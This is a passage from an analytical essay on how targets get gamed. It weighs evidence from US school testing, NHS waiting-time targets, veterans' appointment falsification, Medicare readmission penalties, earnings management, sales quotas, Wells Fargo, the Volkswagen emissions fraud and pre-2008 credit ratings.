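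States that improved more on their own tests usually improved more on NAEP too. A correlation near 0.8 would be very surprising if a measure simply stopped working once it became a target, as Strathern's sentence suggests. But the estimates imply that an extra true gain of 0.10 on a state test went with an extra gain of only 0.04 to 0.05 on NAEP. Before the correction for linking error, the figure is less than 0.03.

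This makes a state test misleading if people take it at face value but fairly useful if they adjust it. As an estimate of the true change on NAEP, the raw state result has a typical error of 0.087. Subtracting the usual excess and pulling extreme results towards the average reduces the error to 0.033, which is lower than the 0.047 for NAEP's own published change, which is based on small samples. But states differ so little that guessing the national average for each one would give an error of about 0.040. The state test still adds some information even after years as a target, so "inflation" describes this pattern much better than "collapse".

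The best evidence for a collapse comes from a small part of the Texas study. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 schools. A school's average on any one of these tests was a good guide to its average on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. Their correlations with the state test were only −0.07 to 0.21, so a school's state result was almost no guide to its results on the other tests. For individual pupils, the state test was still a fairly good guide, with correlations around 0.5. Klein and colleagues were rightly reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of Texas. But if the pattern is common, a target can make comparisons between schools, on which the rewards depend, unreliable while leaving comparisons between pupils or states mostly intact.

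### Whether tests without stakes make good audits

Richard Phelps, an American testing researcher who defends standardised tests, objects to checking scores this way because pupils who know that a test does not count may not try. A low score may then reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of knowledge. Phelps also blames inflated scores more on lax security than on high stakes.

Klein and colleagues reply that low effort should be about the same each year. It would lower every NAEP score without affecting the trend, and the audit compares trends. For effort to explain the whole gap since 2009, pupils would have had to try less hard on NAEP in each successive round, enough to lower their scores by a quarter of a standard deviation over ten years. That is possible, but I know of no good evidence for it.

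The Chicago retest is more direct evidence of how much low effort reduces scores. Supervisors stressed that the result would not affect the pupils, who therefore had little reason to try. The randomly chosen classes lost only 2.3 points, and the classes with large but unsuspicious gains did slightly better in reading and lost 3.3 points in mathematics. Low effort may explain a drop of that size, but not the 16 points that the most suspicious classes lost. The pupils were 8 to 14 years old and from one city, and bored older teenagers might behave differently.

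Phelps has a good point about security, and Jacob and Levitt also think that proper safeguards could greatly reduce the kind of cheating they found, at fairly low cost. But locking up this year's test does not stop a teacher from spending a month of lessons on last year's questions.

### Learning under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 let researchers test whether setting a target for schools made children learn more or less than they otherwise would have. It required every state to test pupils in grades 3 to 8 in reading and mathematics each year, and to aim for all of them to be proficient by 2014. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and repeatedly fell short faced increasingly severe penalties, such as having their staff replaced.

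Inflation continued under the law. Education Week (2007) reported that the share of California fourth graders rated proficient in reading was 15 percentage points higher on the state test than on NAEP in 2002, and 27 points higher in 2006. Percentages like these can exaggerate a difference, because they depend on how many pupils score near the pass mark.

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) estimated the law's effect on learning by comparing NAEP scores in states with and without similar penalties before 2002. The law changed much less in the states that already had them. For example, if scores rose 0.3 standard deviations above their old trend in the newly affected states and 0.1 above it in the others, the estimated effect would be 0.2 standard deviations.

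Dee and Jacob found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to take an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. Eighth graders improved less, and the gains were mainly among those who had been doing badly. They found no consistent gain in fourth-grade reading. Coaching for state tests is unlikely to explain the gains, because they appeared on NAEP. The method assumes that, without the law, both groups of states would have departed from their old trends by the same amount. Dee and Jacob checked several ways this assumption could fail, such as states excluding more pupils from NAEP, and found no sign of bias.

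So the law seems to have improved pupils' mathematics without changing their reading, while state tests exaggerated the progress. But averages can hide losses. Dee and Jacob cite work by Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach, who found that Chicago pupils close to the pass mark improved after the law, while the weakest did no better or did worse. Schools had a reason to concentrate on pupils who needed only a little help to pass. Reading and mathematics scores also don't show what happened to history or art. Randomised trials of teacher pay test incentives more cleanly, though they don't test a whole national system.

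The federal government began exempting states from parts of the law in 2011, and in 2015 Congress replaced it with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the tests but gave states more freedom in how they treated failing schools. By then, NAEP scores had begun to fall. The average changes that reardon and colleagues report add up to a drop of about 0.08 standard deviations between 2013 and 2019, and scores fell by another 0.14 between 2019 and 2022.

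As of 2026, people still disagree about whether weaker accountability contributed to this. Those who think it did point to the timing and the evidence that the original pressure had worked. Others blame smartphones, cuts to school budgets after the 2008 recession, new curricula or, for the later years, school closures in the pandemic. The timing alone cannot settle the question, because most states received exemptions within a few years of one another, leaving few unaffected states for a comparison like Dee and Jacob's.

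The pattern across subjects gives some reason to doubt that weaker accountability was the main cause of the decline. Excluding the pandemic, NAEP reading scores in both grades have fallen by about 0.04 standard deviations per two-year period since 2015, while fourth-grade mathematics scores have risen slightly. If scores fell because schools lost the benefits of the old law, fourth-grade mathematics should have suffered most, because Dee and Jacob found the largest benefit there. Weaker accountability could still have contributed in ways that their study of the law's first years would not reveal.

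The gap between state tests and NAEP did not clearly shrink after the change either. It was 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations in each two-year period from 2015 to 2019 and again from 2022 to 2024. Either the remaining pressure was enough to keep inflating scores, or much of the gap comes from differences in what the tests cover.

Researchers had exposed the inflation early. The Texas audit appeared in 2000, six years after the state brought its testing programme fully into force, and the Kentucky audit took about as long. Yet just over a year after the Texas audit, Congress extended a similar system to the whole country. The new law required states to take part in NAEP but attached no consequences when a state's own scores rose much faster than its NAEP scores. Change eventually came mainly because the promise that every pupil would be proficient by 2014 was impossible to keep. Ho and Polikoff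 see a recurring pattern in American school policy, in which politicians set unrealistic goals and then gradually relax them. The inflation never became urgent enough to correct, and some of it had probably lasted about thirty years by 2024.

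## Hospital targets: gaming alongside real gains

Hospitals are a good place to test whether a gamed target can still do good, because researchers can check the results against deaths, much as they use NAEP to audit state tests. Deaths are much harder for a hospital to misreport than waiting times, but they miss most poor care, which does not kill anyone.

### Star ratings in England

The tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) provides most hospital care in England. Its patients had faced long waits for treatment for decades. From 2001 the government gave each NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times. Managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs, while successful trusts got more freedom. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan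 and Hood, 2006) calls this "targets and terror" and compares it to a watered-down version of Soviet planning.

The reported results improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Before the ratings, some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. By early 2003 even the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

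Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming.

| Target | What some organisations did |
|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Recorded slower responses as taking less than 8 minutes |
| Emergency patients leave the department within 4 hours | Kept patients in ambulances outside, or brought in extra staff while officials were measuring |
| Emergency patients who need a bed get one within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds |
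| Family doctors see patients within 48 hours | Refused to book appointments further ahead |
| New eye patients get an appointment quickly | Cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments |

The last of these did serious harm. At one large hospital, 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of the delayed follow-ups, and the true number is probably higher.

Nobody systematically audited the figures, so the extent of the gaming is unknown. Spot checks found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 trusts, and another investigation found signs of altered response times at a third of ambulance trusts. Bevan and Hood could not tell how far gaming had offset the improvements.

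In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left emergency departments within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier. Patients' memories are imperfect, but the surveys suggest that waits did get shorter and that the official figures exaggerated how short they were.

### England compared with Scotland

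The government also set a maximum wait for planned operations, which fell in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to 6 months by the end of 2005. Scotland's health service had much the same policies as England's until 1999, but Scotland did not adopt England's sanctions or publish each hospital's waiting times. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used Scotland to estimate what would have happened in England without the targets.

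They found that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which is longer than nine-tenths of all waits, by 55 days. The shortest waits rose by about a day. English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned care, relative to Scotland, and did not treat fewer emergencies.

More than half of the relative improvement came from longer waits in Scotland, and English waits fell only modestly. The estimate therefore depends on whether English waits would also have lengthened without the regime. Propper and colleagues think so, partly because Wales and Northern Ireland, which also lacked the regime, followed similar trends. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, which differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed, and also found that the English regime reduced waiting.

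Death rates do not suggest that hospitals achieved this by neglecting other patients. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 1.7%. Among heart attack patients, it fell by 2.1 points, from about 16%. The targets may not have caused these falls, because death rates did not change more in the English hospitals under the most pressure, but there is no sign that the targets increased deaths.

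Hospitals under pressure did manipulate their waiting lists. When the share of waiting patients who were about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, a hospital admitted just under 1% more patients. It also suspended about 2% more patients from the list, which paused their recorded waiting time, and removed about 2.5% more from it entirely. Some of these suspensions and removals may have been sensible upkeep of the list. But the death rates cover only people whom hospitals treated, so they would leave out anyone who came off the list and never had an operation. Propper and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is probably the best reason to doubt that the targets were harmless.

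### The four-hour emergency target

The best evidence that a gamed target saved lives comes from England's emergency departments. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95% in November 2010. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency visit.

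Staff responded to the target at the last moment, with more than 10% of patients leaving the department in the final ten minutes before the deadline (IFS, *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, 2020). Falsified times could produce such a spike. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye checked the last digit of each recorded wait, since the ten digits should appear about equally often if nobody is inventing numbers. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of the records.

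The target applied to every hospital, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began, so Gruber and colleagues could not directly compare waits with and without it. They instead estimated its effect from the spike in departures just before four hours. Using 24.7 million visits from 2011 to 2013, they drew a smooth curve through the numbers of patients who left after less than 3 hours or more than about 6 hours 40 minutes, where they assumed that the target had no effect. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each time in between without the target. The surplus over that estimate just before four hours consisted of patients whom hospitals had hurried to meet the target.

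The next question was whether hurrying these patients changed how many died. Suppose 100 patients leave in the hour before the deadline. Of these, 80 would have left then anyway, and 2% of such patients normally die within 30 days. The other 20 would have left later, and 4% of such patients normally die within 30 days. If hurrying makes no difference, we should expect 2.4% of the 100 to die. If only 2.1% do, the target seems to have prevented 0.3 deaths per 100 patients.

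Gruber and colleagues found that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Deaths within 30 days fell by about 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year the reduction was 0.3 points, or 3%, so some of the patients saved at first died within months. The IFS estimates that the target still prevented about 15,000 deaths in 2012–13. Gruber and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2023 with the same 21-minute and 14% estimates.

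The target also distorted decisions. Doctors admitted 12% more of the affected patients to hospital, often apparently just to stop the clock, since these admissions led to little extra treatment. Average costs rose by about 5%. The extra admissions do not seem to explain the lives saved, because deaths fell by about the same amount when wards were crowded and doctors made fewer extra admissions. Deaths fell most among patients with the illnesses where the target had shortened waits most. The IFS reports that people with sepsis, strokes and other conditions that need quick treatment benefited most, while several cancers showed no effect.

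A 14% fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a 21-minute reduction, which gives some reason to doubt the study's assumptions. If doctors had hurried the healthiest of the slow patients, the death rate before the deadline would look low even if nobody had been saved. Gruber and colleagues found that the hurried patients were similar in age to the other slow patients and slightly sicker on past records, which would make the study underestimate the fall in deaths. But doctors may have noticed signs of better health that were not in the records. The study also measures time from when a patient enters the department, so it would miss harm to people waiting in ambulances outside.

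Other research only moderately supports the finding. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than 5 million English patients. The study linked waits of six to eight hours before admission to one extra death for every 82 patients delayed. Sicker people may also wait longer, so the delays may not have caused all these deaths. In Australia, a similar four-hour rule reduced crowding, but Open Forum reports that its effect on deaths within 30 days remained unsettled after a study of 16 hospitals.

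The English study estimates what would have happened if hospitals had lost the incentive but kept the staff and computer systems they had acquired because of it. The full effect of introducing the target could be larger or smaller, though it seems unlikely to go in the opposite direction on average.

### Mid Staffordshire

The same target did harm at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands, run by the Mid Staffordshire trust. Between about 2005 and 2009, staff left patients without food, water or pain relief, and sometimes in soiled beds. Robert Francis, the lawyer who led two official inquiries, blamed a board preoccupied with targets, its finances and winning "foundation" status, which gave trusts more independence.

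In the emergency department, managers moved doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor problems whose waits were about to exceed four hours. A nurse, Helene Donnelly, told the inquiry that senior nurses had made staff falsify waiting times. But the trust had also set out to save £10 million in 2006–07, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 jobs. The savings target probably did more damage than the four-hour target, though each made the other's effects worse, because a department with too few nurses has few honest ways to shorten waits.

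Newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 patients had died needlessly. This range came from comparing the hospital's deaths with the number statisticians expected, given its patients' ages and illnesses. Francis warned that it was unsafe to infer any number of avoidable deaths from such figures. Deaths may be hard to fake, but the expected number depends on what hospital staff record about their patients. When the high death rate appeared in 2007, the trust attributed it to poor recording of diagnoses and concentrated on improving the records.

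Relatives began campaigning in late 2007. In February 2008, one regulator granted the trust the foundation status it wanted. In March 2009, another, the health regulator, published a damning report. Poor care lasted about four years, and Francis did not complete the second inquiry until 2013.

### Falsified waiting times for American veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. In 2011 it set a 14-day target for appointment waits, and managers' performance reviews took waiting times into account. The system measured the wait from the date the patient wanted. A clerk could find the next free appointment, perhaps three months away, and enter its date as the one the patient wanted, which made the recorded wait zero.

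In April 2014 a retired doctor from the Phoenix hospital alleged that up to 40 patients had died while waiting for care. The department's inspector general reviewed the cases of 226 veterans who had sought a first appointment there and found that they had waited 115 days on average, while Phoenix had reported an average of 24. About 1,700 veterans who were waiting were not on the official list. A national audit found that 13% of scheduling staff had been told to enter a different date from the one the patient had asked for. It also concluded that the 14-day target had been unattainable.

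The evidence that delays caused deaths is much weaker than the headlines suggested. The inspector general reviewed the cases of more than 3,400 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care. Six of the 28 had died, but the review could not establish that the delays were the cause. Many veterans would have waited a long time even without a target, because demand had outgrown the number of doctors. The clearest failure was therefore the extreme inflation of reported performance, though the false figures also hid the need for more staff. A senior official had listed many of the scheduling tricks in a 2010 memo, but change came only after a public scandal four years later. The secretary of veterans affairs resigned, the department dropped the 14-day target, and within months Congress provided about $16 billion for extra staff and private care.

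### US penalties for readmissions

Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, pays for many patients who return to hospital soon after leaving. Some return because the hospital discharged them too early or gave them poor instructions. A 2010 law therefore introduced penalties for hospitals with too many readmissions within 30 days of treatment for heart failure, heart attacks or pneumonia. The maximum penalty was 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments when the penalties began in October 2012, and it later rose to 3%.

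Reported readmissions fell, but Christopher Ody and colleagues found in 2019 that about half of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for these conditions came from a paperwork change that let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim. The extra diagnoses made patients look sicker, so hospitals' results looked better after the adjustment.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalties also increased deaths. A hospital can reduce readmissions by looking after patients better at home, or by turning away people who need a bed. People who are turned away do not count as readmissions, even if they die at home.

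A 2018 study by Rishi Wadhera and colleagues divided ten years of Medicare data, covering about 8 million hospital stays, into four equal periods. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital rose by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the law, by 0.49 points after the law passed, and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the share was stable before the law, then rose by 0.26 points after it passed and by another 0.44 after the penalties began. Deaths after heart attacks did not show this pattern. Ankur Gupta and colleagues studied 115,000 heart failure patients and found that readmissions fell while the share who died within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.

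Rohan Khera and colleagues found in similar Medicare data that deaths after discharge had been rising steadily since before the law, with no clear change when it passed or when the penalties began. Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues found that hospitals that cut readmissions more tended to have slightly better trends in deaths. We would expect the opposite if turning patients away was killing them. Wadhera's own results also weaken the case for harm, because deaths within 45 days of admission, rather than discharge, did not rise significantly faster after the penalties began. Part of the increase after discharge may reflect dying patients leaving hospital sooner, for example for hospice care.

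The penalties could plausibly have harmed some heart failure patients, but the evidence does not establish that they did, because they applied almost everywhere at once and a small change in deaths is hard to separate from an existing trend. The benefits were smaller than officials first thought, so even a small increase in deaths could have outweighed them.

### Waiting targets and league tables in 2025 and 2026

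England still has waiting targets but has long failed to meet them. In October 2026, about 65% of waits for planned treatment were under 18 weeks, against a target of 92% that the NHS had missed for around a decade (Kirby, 2026, *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*). The Health Foundation, a think tank, projected that on recent trends, by 2029 it would take 35 weeks to treat 92% of patients. The Institute for Government, in *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026), judges that performance has stabilised, but that the government is making too many competing demands for the NHS to achieve any of its goals.

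In September 2025 the government began ranking all trusts in quarterly league tables. It said that senior managers at persistently failing trusts could lose pay, according to the British Orthopaedic Association (2025). Officials initially sort trusts into four equal groups by performance, according to West Bridgford Wire, a local news site. A quarter of trusts therefore start in the bottom group even if every trust has improved, whereas it was possible for every hospital to meet the maximum wait set in the 2000s.

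The ranking also combines very different things. A trust with a budget deficit cannot rise above the third of four groups. NHS Providers, which represents trusts, calls this rule too blunt. The Nuffield Trust objects in *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) that the tables omit many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival. Bevan and Hood described a similar problem with the star ratings, which were unrelated to the quality of hospitals' adult intensive care. In November 2026 the Health Foundation identified five problems with the tables and called for a simpler, more consistent method, according to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Snakes and ladders* (2026). There is no good evidence yet on whether the tables have changed patients' care or survival.

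### Why some targets helped

The English waiting targets probably helped because the proxy was close to the goal. Long waits are bad for patients in themselves, and most real ways of shortening them, such as faster tests or more operations, are good for patients. Readmissions are harder to interpret. A readmission can mean that the first treatment failed or that a doctor responded properly when a patient got worse, and a penalty discourages both.

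It also mattered whether staff could meet the target honestly. The English government announced its maximum waits years ahead and increased spending at the same time. Propper and colleagues suggest that this gave hospitals time to reorganise, and that staff may have worked harder because they too thought the waits were too long. The veterans' clinics had too few doctors to see everyone within 14 days, and Stafford was cutting nurses. Like the Soviet managers with impossible plans, staff in both places could often improve the figures only by falsifying them or by taking care away from someone else.

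These conclusions are tentative, partly because the evidence of gains comes from national averages, while the evidence of the worst harms comes from inquiries into single institutions. The four-hour target could save thousands of lives across England and still make care worse in Stafford. One bad hospital would hardly change national death rates, and those rates would not reflect the loss of sight that 25 patients suffered.

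The amount of gaming was a poor guide to the harm it did. Emergency departments' rush to move patients out just before the four-hour limit was one of the most visible distortions in the NHS, but most of those patients did leave sooner. In Phoenix, clerks changed only the records, so patients gained nothing, and the people who could have paid for more doctors saw a false average wait of 24 days.

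## Companies that gamed their own metrics or their regulators' tests

Researchers can sometimes estimate the financial cost of a bad target more easily in a company than in a hospital, because companies keep their accounts in money. The best-known cases are frauds, which attracted attention because they were extreme. Managing profits to meet a forecast and paying salespeople a higher rate once they pass a quota are ordinary practices, and they are a better guide to the usual damage.

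### Profits that just meet the forecast

Investors want to know how much a company will earn over many years. They can't observe that, so they compare its quarterly earnings with stock analysts' forecasts. Even a small miss can sharply lower the share price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when the company missed the forecast for one quarter by a cent.

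Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, asked 401 finance executives, mostly at American public companies, what they would do to avoid missing an earnings target. One question described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%, so the project was worth doing. But starting it would reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected $1.90 a share.

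| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

Graham and his co-authors conclude from the middle row that 41% of managers would reject a good project in order to meet the forecast. This probably overstates the effect of the forecast, because the chance of rejection was already 20% when the project would not have caused a miss. The difference of 21 percentage points is a fairer estimate. But even that may be too high, because executives were least willing to go ahead in the bottom row, where the company was heading for $1.40 and would miss the forecast either way. Many of them may dislike reporting lower earnings, whatever the forecast.

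*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) reports that 80% of the executives surveyed said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55% would delay a project even at "a small sacrifice in value", and 78% would give up some value to make earnings smoother. One executive's company had four very valuable projects and enough capital for all of them, but pursued only two because the others might have caused it to miss its next few targets. Some finance chiefs also avoided beating a forecast by much because they feared analysts would expect more next time. Soviet managers faced the same ratchet effect.

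Graham and colleagues claim that companies destroy more value in these legal ways than the famous accounting frauds did, but they don't calculate a total. Only about one in ten of the executives they approached responded, and their survey answers may differ from what they do.

The executives were much less willing to admit to adjusting their accounts. The survey took place soon after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and one finance chief said that auditors can question an accounting choice but can't easily challenge a decision to postpone maintenance. If so, stricter auditing may have pushed some companies from inflating the proxy to the more damaging practice of displacement, in which they sacrifice useful work such as maintenance to meet a target.

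Shore (2023) found evidence that accounting adjustments were still important. When brokerage firms merge, some analysts stop covering a company, so the average earnings forecast for it can change for reasons unrelated to its business. Shore used these changes to isolate the effect of the forecast, and found that reported earnings moved with it one for one. Companies made the adjustment through accruals, accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from when the cash is received or paid.

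*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) comes closest to estimating what would happen without earnings targets. Among large American companies, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at those that just met their earnings forecast than at those that just missed it. Terry warns that this comparison is not causal, because companies have some control over whether they meet the forecast. To estimate the overall cost, Terry built a model of the economy, fitted it to the data and removed the pressure to meet short-term targets.

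In this model the targets raise a company's value by about 1%, because they restrain managers who would otherwise spend too much on research for the sake of prestige. They also slow economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and make the public about 1% worse off, because much of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company that pays for it. Shareholders therefore have no reason to abandon targets that harm everyone else. The estimate assumes that managers left alone would overspend on research. If they wouldn't, the targets would not benefit shareholders.

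Workers may also be harmed. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel matched American workplace injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the companies that owned the workplaces. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, injury rates were 5 to 15% higher when a company was under the most pressure to meet expectations. However, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow. Both could be true, because analysts can question companies about safety as well as create pressure to save money on it.

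### Salespeople and the end of the quarter

Sales staff face some of the strongest incentives inside companies. *A Practical Approach to Sales Compensation* (Chung, Kim and Syam, 2020) reports that American organisations spend about $200 billion a year on sales staff pay. Much of that pay depends on reaching a quota within a fixed period, so the date of a sale can matter as much as its size.

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for signs of this in manufacturing companies' sales. Companies end their financial years in different months, so Oyer could separate the effect of a deadline from that of Christmas or the summer. Oyer found that sales were higher at the end of a company's financial year and lower at the start of the next. Some salespeople may have worked harder as the deadline approached, and some may have moved orders from one year to the other.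 Moving an order costs little unless someone has to pay the customer to agree.

In business software, commission rates often rise with a salesperson's total for the quarter, which gives salespeople a reason to move deals into the same quarter. Suppose the rate is 2% on the first $1 million and 10% on anything above it, and a salesperson has two deals worth $1 million each. Closing one in each quarter earns the salesperson $40,000, while closing both in the same quarter earns $120,000. The salesperson can offer the second customer a 20% discount to sign early and still earn $100,000, but the company loses $200,000 in revenue and pays $60,000 more in commission.

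Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured how much a leading software company lost when its salespeople timed deals to raise their own pay. The data cover nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years (Kwak 2014, *The Cost of Comp Plans*). For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and compared this with the discount. Salespeople gave significantly bigger discounts when the timing raised their pay, which cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. With about 1,100 deals a year averaging $350,000, that is $23 million to $31 million a year.

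This is the cost of the gaming alone. Kwak, who used to work in the industry, points out that the scheme may still pay for itself if it makes people work harder. Kwak also reports Larkin's suggestion that the scheme attracts overconfident salespeople, who overestimate their chances of earning the higher rates and so work harder than they rationally should. The scheme may also survive because experienced staff would see any replacement as an attempt to cut their pay.

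Rigoglioso (2011) reports that a large American company's sales rose by $1 million a month, about 9%, when it removed its quotas, as researchers at Stanford had recommended. The salespeople still earned commission, so the company had improved its incentives rather than replaced them with a plain salary. Together with Larkin's result, this suggests that a badly designed sales target can cost a company several per cent of its revenue for years without threatening its survival.

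### Wells Fargo

Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo met their quotas by opening accounts that customers had not asked for.

The bank's executives chose the proxy themselves, after noticing that customers with many of the bank's products were more profitable and less likely to leave. They set out to raise the number of products per household, and so made the same mistake as the teacher in Manheim's example who awarded marks for asking questions. Customers who trust a bank choose to do more business with it, but opening another account for them does not create that trust. The goal was eight products. John Stumpf, the chief executive, explained in the 2010 annual report that eight rhymed with "great". The bank also reported the average to investors every quarter, which made it harder to let the figure fall.

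Wells Fargo's branch managers had to meet daily sales targets, and many staff risked losing their jobs if they fell short. Some pressed customers to take accounts they didn't need. Others opened accounts without permission, briefly moved customers' money into them to make them look active, or issued debit cards and chose the PINs themselves. In 2017 consultants who had reviewed 165 million accounts opened since 2009 identified up to 3.5 million, or about 2%, as possibly unauthorised.

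The direct cost to customers was small on average. About 190,000 of the accounts had incurred fees, and the bank refunded a little over $6 million, though some customers' credit records were also damaged. Staff probably suffered more, since the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for improper sales over five years, and others lost their jobs or left because they would not cheat. The bank almost certainly lost money from the quotas once the penalties are counted, but it is hard to say whether it gained from them before the scandal, because nobody seems to have estimated how many real sales they produced.

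Warnings reached managers long before the public learned of the problem. An investigation for the bank's independent directors, published in 2017, traced it back to at least 2002, when almost everyone at one Colorado branch was found to have gamed a sales campaign. In 2004 the bank's own investigators warned that cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and suggested reducing or eliminating the sales goals. The bank kept the goals and went on dismissing the people who cheated to meet them, about 1% of branch staff each year. Stumpf took this as a sign that the other 99% were behaving well. Federal bank examiners knew of 700 whistleblower complaints about the incentives by early 2010, but did not follow them up properly.

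The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the pressure on Wells Fargo staff to meet sales goals in December 2013, and the city sued the bank in 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties, and within weeks it ended its branch sales goals. The misconduct had lasted about 14 years, nearly three of them after the newspaper's report. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing, a restriction it kept until June 2025. The bank paid another $3 billion in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty to obstructing bank examiners and received three years' probation.

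Experiments suggest that managers easily mistake a measure for the strategy itself, but executives at Wells Fargo had fourteen years of evidence that the measure no longer matched the strategy.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's engineers gamed a proxy set by regulators. American rules limited new diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, because these gases damage lungs and help form other pollutants. Regulators could not monitor every car on the road, so they relied on a laboratory test in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

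In about 2006, Volkswagen's engineers realised that their new diesel engine could not meet the American emissions limit at the cost and performance the company wanted. They wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the speed pattern and a steering wheel that never turned. The software switched the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold the cars in America as "clean diesels" from 2008, and eventually admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software.

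Researchers exposed this fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, believed that American diesels were cleaner than European ones and wanted to show European regulators what was possible. It paid engineers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment in the back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The cars that the team then tested in a laboratory all passed.

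The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars that December, but California's regulator tested them again and found that the problem remained. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its models for the following year. The cars had been on sale for seven years, including 16 months after the road tests had revealed a serious problem. The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

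Researchers estimated the deaths by modelling how the extra pollution spread and how dangerous it was. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that emissions from the American cars up to that year would cause about 59 early deaths, with a plausible range of 10 to 150. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated that the 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe. Diane Alexander and Hannes Schwandt used American health records and found that each additional affected car per thousand cars in a county was associated with a 1.9% rise in the rate of low birth weight. The models of early deaths therefore probably miss some of the harm.

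All these figures compare the cars with cars that obeyed the limit. Europe offers some evidence on what would have happened with no limit. The European limit on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars fell by 64% between 2000 and 2009, but David Carslaw and colleagues measured emissions at British roadsides and found that they had hardly changed. Manufacturers could produce most of that gap without software like Volkswagen's, by tuning engines to a gentle and predictable test. Test results improved with almost no matching fall in real emissions. People therefore breathed much dirtier air than governments had planned, though it is less clear that the air was dirtier than it would have been with no test.

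Regulators could have anticipated that carmakers might build diesel cars that controlled pollution properly only under test conditions. In 1998 makers of truck engines paid about $1 billion to settle American charges that their engines did the same. The European Commission's own scientists reported in 2011 that diesel cars far exceeded emissions limits on the road, but Europe did not add a road test to its approval process until 2017.

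### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings may be the most expensive proxy failure in business. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the highest rating, AAA, means that default is extremely unlikely. Regulators had built ratings into their rules. An American bank needed at least $4 of its own capital to absorb losses on $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for $100 of AAA securities made from such loans. Many pension and money market funds could buy only highly rated securities. The banks that created the securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

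To make a mortgage security, a bank pooled thousands of loans and divided the income into layers called tranches. The top tranche was paid first, so it was the safest. The bank made more money when an agency rated more of the pool AAA, and it could test different structures against the agencies' published models until one just passed.

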